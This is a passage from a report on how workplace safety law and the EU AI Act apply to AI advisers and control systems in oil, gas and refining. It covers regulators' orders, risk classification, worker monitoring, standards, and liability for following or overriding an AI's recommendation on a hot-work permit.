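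The audit found three breaches, in technology qualification, analyses and the handling of non-conformities. Havtil (2026) called them serious, both individually and together, and issued an order on 5 February. Vår Energi had two weeks to produce a binding plan. Before using the systems, the company must set criteria for their development, testing and use that represent real operating conditions, and show through qualification that the technology can meet the safety requirements.

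Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled oil company, had a similar problem. In June 2022, Havtil ordered it to set criteria for NOVOS, which was then in use on five facilities. By September 2025, Equinor had installed NOVOS on more facilities, although it still rated the technology as "ready for first use". Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), issued that December, requires Equinor to finish qualifying NOVOS before using it on any further facility, with a deadline of 1 June 2026.

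These systems control drilling equipment, so a permit adviser wouldn't need the same tests. But the rule behind both orders covers any new technology or method, with or without AI, and a vendor's assurance would probably be no more acceptable for an adviser than for drilling equipment. The finding about integration also applies, because the refinery's maintenance database, risk model and permit software could each pass their own tests while a blank date field between them makes an overdue detector look up to date. It is still unclear how strictly Havtil would apply the rule to software that only advises.

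### Britain's general duties

British law has similar requirements but less detail about AI. HSE says that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies whatever technology a company uses, because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. A company has to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and reduce the risk, including from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. The limit on how much it must do is set by the gross disproportion test, which lowered the threshold for postponing the weld.

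The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require the risk assessment to be "suitable and sufficient". LegalVision's *What Are An Employer's Core Health And Safety Duties?* adds that a business with five or more employees must record the assessment, and that the business's duties extend to contractors. The refinery therefore owes a duty to the welder even if another firm employs him. It needs to assess the adviser as well as the weld, since an assessment of the weld alone would probably not cover a misleading screen or a tired approver.

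HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI. It doesn't appear to have done so by early October 2026, although its planning year runs until the end of March. The existing duties apply in the meantime. HSE has also announced separate guidance on robots that work beside people. In HSE's *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026), its chief scientific adviser, Andrew Curran, said that health and safety law was no barrier to adopting these robots but that fear of non-compliance was holding companies back. The same may be true of AI recommendations. Guidance would give companies more confidence and inspectors a clearer standard to hold them to.

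### Where HSSE systems fall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The examples below show how typical HSSE systems would probably be classified.

| Use | Likely position | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that closes a valve in a public gas network after a leak | High-risk, as a safety component of listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
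| Cameras that score each worker's safety behaviour | High-risk, as monitoring of workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in equipment for explosive atmospheres | High-risk if the equipment requires third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Advice to postpone a refinery weld | Probably outside the high-risk class | No high-risk duties |
| Cameras that infer workers' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Already in force |

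The infrastructure list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil refining, steelmaking, mining and construction aren't on it, which is the main reason the permit adviser probably falls outside the class. A refinery that also supplies heat or power to the public should check that part of its operations separately.

An AI system that only gives advice can still have a safety function. Under the Omnibus, it has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. A vendor that sells its system as a way to prevent fires would have trouble arguing that it is only for user assistance. Because the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, a vendor has a reason to make stronger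 safety claims in its advertising than in its legal documents. The refinery should compare the two before signing a contract.

A new feature can also change the classification. If the adviser began to rank welders by their record of unsafe acts and assign jobs accordingly, it would be monitoring workers and allocating tasks by personal behaviour, both of which are on the high-risk list. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

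Both the provider of a high-risk system and the company using it have oversight duties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which means they can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. DNV's *Forsvarlig bruk av KI i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2024) discusses this duty alongside Havtil's rules on barriers. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. The refinery could sensibly do all this for its adviser even if the Act doesn't require it, because an approver needs authority whether or not the system is classed as high-risk.

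These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The EU attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement affects only the AI Act, so a company can't use it to justify delaying a risk assessment under ordinary safety law.

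The AI Act's literacy duty applies whatever the permit adviser's class. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support its development, so the refinery must still take steps to help its approvers understand the system but has more freedom to choose them.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act in which sector rules take priority. Most of the Act won't apply directly to these machines, but the sector rules will eventually include matching requirements for high-risk AI. Until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The change matters for a mine truck that brakes when its camera detects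 a person, but much less for software that advises on permits, because it isn't part of a machine.

### Worker data and consultation

A portable gas monitor that transmits its position can become a surveillance device because it records where the worker carrying it goes. British data protection law requires companies to process such data lawfully, transparently and only as far as necessary. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Workplace*, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of AI carries significant risk for individuals, and covert monitoring can lead to claims of constructive dismissal. The EU's data protection law is similar.

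Whether the refinery can justify location tags depends on how it uses the data. It can easily justify using them for a headcount in an evacuation, and could delete each worker's route at the end of the shift. Keeping the routes to see who takes long breaks would be much harder to justify on safety grounds. It would also give workers a reason to leave their tags in a locker, which would make the evacuation headcount wrong.

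The AI Act bans inferring emotions at work, but the ban doesn't cover cameras that detect tired drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. If a company also uses the cameras to evaluate drivers, however, they could fall into the Act's high-risk class. In May, the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) published *Vision-AI guidelines for HSSE applications* (2026) to help companies with cameras of this kind. IOGP says that the guidelines include ethical safeguards and that the technology can lead to better coaching conversations if it is introduced well.

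Norwegian companies must involve workers in every phase, and Australian companies must consult them before introducing technology that may affect safety. Consulting workers before purchase can also save money. For example, a welder may know that the nearest detector is usually upwind of the pump, and adding wind direction to the specification costs the refinery far less than adding it to a finished product.

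### Australia and the United States

Safe Work Australia develops the model laws on which most Australian states base their own, but it isn't a regulator. Its guidance on AI, which Thomsons' *AI at work* (2026) dates to 23 July 2026, applies existing duties to the technology. The employer's duty is close to the British one. Designers of AI have their own duty to make products safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and to tell buyers about the hazards they have found and how to control them.

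Safe Work Australia identifies risks in relying on technology to assess fatigue without proper human interpretation, and in designing jobs that increasingly consist of reviewing AI output. Companies must also review their safety controls before any change that may bring new risks, such as a software update. At the refinery, this would include the vendor's model change every six months.

New South Wales has gone further with an Act on "digital work systems", defined as algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. The Act makes explicit that an employer's main safety duty covers these systems. It received assent on 18 February 2026, but according to SafeWork NSW, most of the Act will start only after the state has published guidelines on a new inspection power. Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* reports that, under the bill, entry permit holders, typically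 union officials, could inspect a system connected with a suspected breach, and the company would have to give them reasonable help. A company would probably find such an inspection difficult if it can't explain its AI system to the staff who approve the system's recommendations.

American federal law covers welding through older rules that don't mention AI. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's process safety standard requires employers to issue a permit for hot work, such as welding, on or near processes that hold large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals, and to consult employees on hazard analyses. A permit drafted by a language model has to meet the same conditions as one written by hand.

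### Voluntary principles and standards

Industry bodies have added their own documents, none of which is law. IOGP (2026) published its principles for responsible use of AI in April as Report 817-1, with guidelines for putting them into practice. The 18-page report deals with transparency in decisions, regulatory compliance, operational safety and governance structures. These are the main international standards:

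| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Functional safety, meaning systems that must work on demand to prevent an accident | Voluntary, though regulators and contracts often rely on them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety-related functions | Voluntary technical report, with no requirements to certify against |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Voluntary, with certification available |
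| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing the risks of AI | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | How boards govern AI | Voluntary guidance |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the refinery has a process for managing AI, but the refinery would still need the kind of testing described earlier to show that the adviser notices overdue detectors.

Voluntary documents can gain legal weight. Under EU law, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A regulator may also expect a company to follow a standard it has adopted. Havtil, for example, asked Vår Energi for the criteria in the DNV practice that the company claimed to follow. Guidance can help establish what an employer should have known. *New Safe Work Australia Guidance*, published on the Victorian union site OHS Reps, explains that the Safe Work Australia document isn't binding in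 Victoria but forms part of the "state of knowledge" about the risks.

### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

An employer keeps its safety duties when it follows AI advice, and it can't defend itself just by pointing out that someone else supplied the software. This is the most settled point in the area. *NSW WHS Laws* (True, 2026) states that a business in New South Wales remains responsible for an algorithm that creates impossible workloads, even if a vendor designed it. Under the ISO (2022) standard, the governing body likewise remains accountable for the organisation's use of AI.

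**The approver** can also have personal duties. In Britain, employees must take reasonable care for the safety of others, and individuals can go to prison for some breaches. An approver who signs a permit without reading it therefore takes a legal risk as well as a physical one. But if the company sends the approver four flagged permits at 7:00 and expects them back by 7:15, an investigator should look first at whoever designed the job.

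The vendor's position varies much more between countries. The Australian duty on designers is fairly broad. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured welder could claim under it without proving the vendor was negligent, but would normally still have to prove that the AI adviser was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor would probably argue that a competent person read the advice and approved it.

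A contract can set how the refinery and its vendor split losses, but it can't transfer the refinery's safety duty. Vendors also tend to cap their liability. If the cap is one year's licence fee of £200,000, the refinery would bear 99.5% of the loss from a £40 million fire.

It is less settled how far an employer can rely on a vendor's expertise. *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?*, an article by the law firm HSF Kramer on Mondaq, raises the question for Australia and points out that company officers may be unable to audit an AI system by traditional methods. The Vår Energi order suggests that employers in Norway cannot rely very far on vendor expertise, at least for drilling.

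### Ignoring a recorded warning

If the adviser recommends postponing the weld, but the approver goes ahead and vapour from the pump ignites, the log will show that the company had been warned. No court appears to have decided how much weight such an entry should carry, but there is good reason to think it could count against the employer.

Knowledge of the hazard matters in all these legal systems. In Australia, what is reasonably practicable depends partly on what the employer knew or ought to have known. An American employer's general duty covers recognised hazards, and a warning in the company's own records is some evidence of recognition. In a British prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more than it did. That would be hard to prove if its own software had recommended a £20,000 precaution that it didn't take.

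The weld's 3.1% chance of a release is well above the 1.1% threshold for postponement that applies with a portable monitor in place. This weakens the employer's obvious reply that nearly all the flags are false alarms. That reply would be much stronger for a permit with a score of 0.5%.

Overriding a warning for a good reason is different from ignoring it. If the approver phoned the technician, learned that the detector had passed its test at 07:00 and confirmed that the pump was empty, the decision to weld may have been reasonable even though it ended badly. The approver needs to record these reasons when making the decision. If approvers override 100 flags in a year, about three of those jobs will lead to a release, and an investigator will focus on those three.

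Getting rid of the log or the adviser would do little to protect managers, because the smell reports and the overdue test would still be in the refinery's records. Deleting warnings after an accident would also look far worse than having overridden one.

Not using AI could also become a breach. The HSF Kramer article argues that as AI safety controls become established, employers may have to adopt them to do what is reasonably practicable. It cites a Queensland mining regulator's safety alert, issued after a serious shuttle car accident, that called on coal mine managers to evaluate further engineering controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. Asking managers to evaluate a control is much weaker than requiring them to install it. The argument is weaker still for permit advisers, because no one has published good evidence that they prevent accidents, and an employer could reasonably ask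 for such evidence before a court treats them as standard.
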